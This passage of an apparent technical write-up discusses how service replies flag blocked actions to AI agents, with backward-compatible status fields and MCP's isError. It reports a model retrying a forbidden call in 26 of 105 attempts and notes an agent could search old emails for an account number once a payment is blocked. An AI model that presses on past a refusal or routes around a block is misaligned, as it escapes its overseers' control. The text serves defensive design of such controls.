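Old programs that look only for `"status": "ok"` will ignore a new verdict field beside it. The records service could keep the old `status` field for a while, sending "ok" only with permitted replies and "error" with the rest. In the notation used earlier, the old reader's rule *d* stays the same, and the new *e* ensures that any remaining mistakes are on the safe side. An old client might still treat a block as an outage and retry, but it would no longer treat it as a success. MCP could make a similar transition, with old clients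 reading `isError` and newer ones checking the added fields first, but Mehan hasn't tested how different programs would handle the mixture.

An agent may understand a clear refusal and carry on anyway, so better wording is only a partial remedy. Even when Mehan's smallest model received the recommended action in a structured field, it wrongly repeated the failed call in 26 of 105 attempts. Preventing a forbidden action requires a control that works whatever the model does, such as a harness that refuses to run the call or a service that withholds the data. The repaired reply contains no bank details, so an agent that ignores the verdict can't use the reply to pay anyone, though it could still search old emails for the account number.
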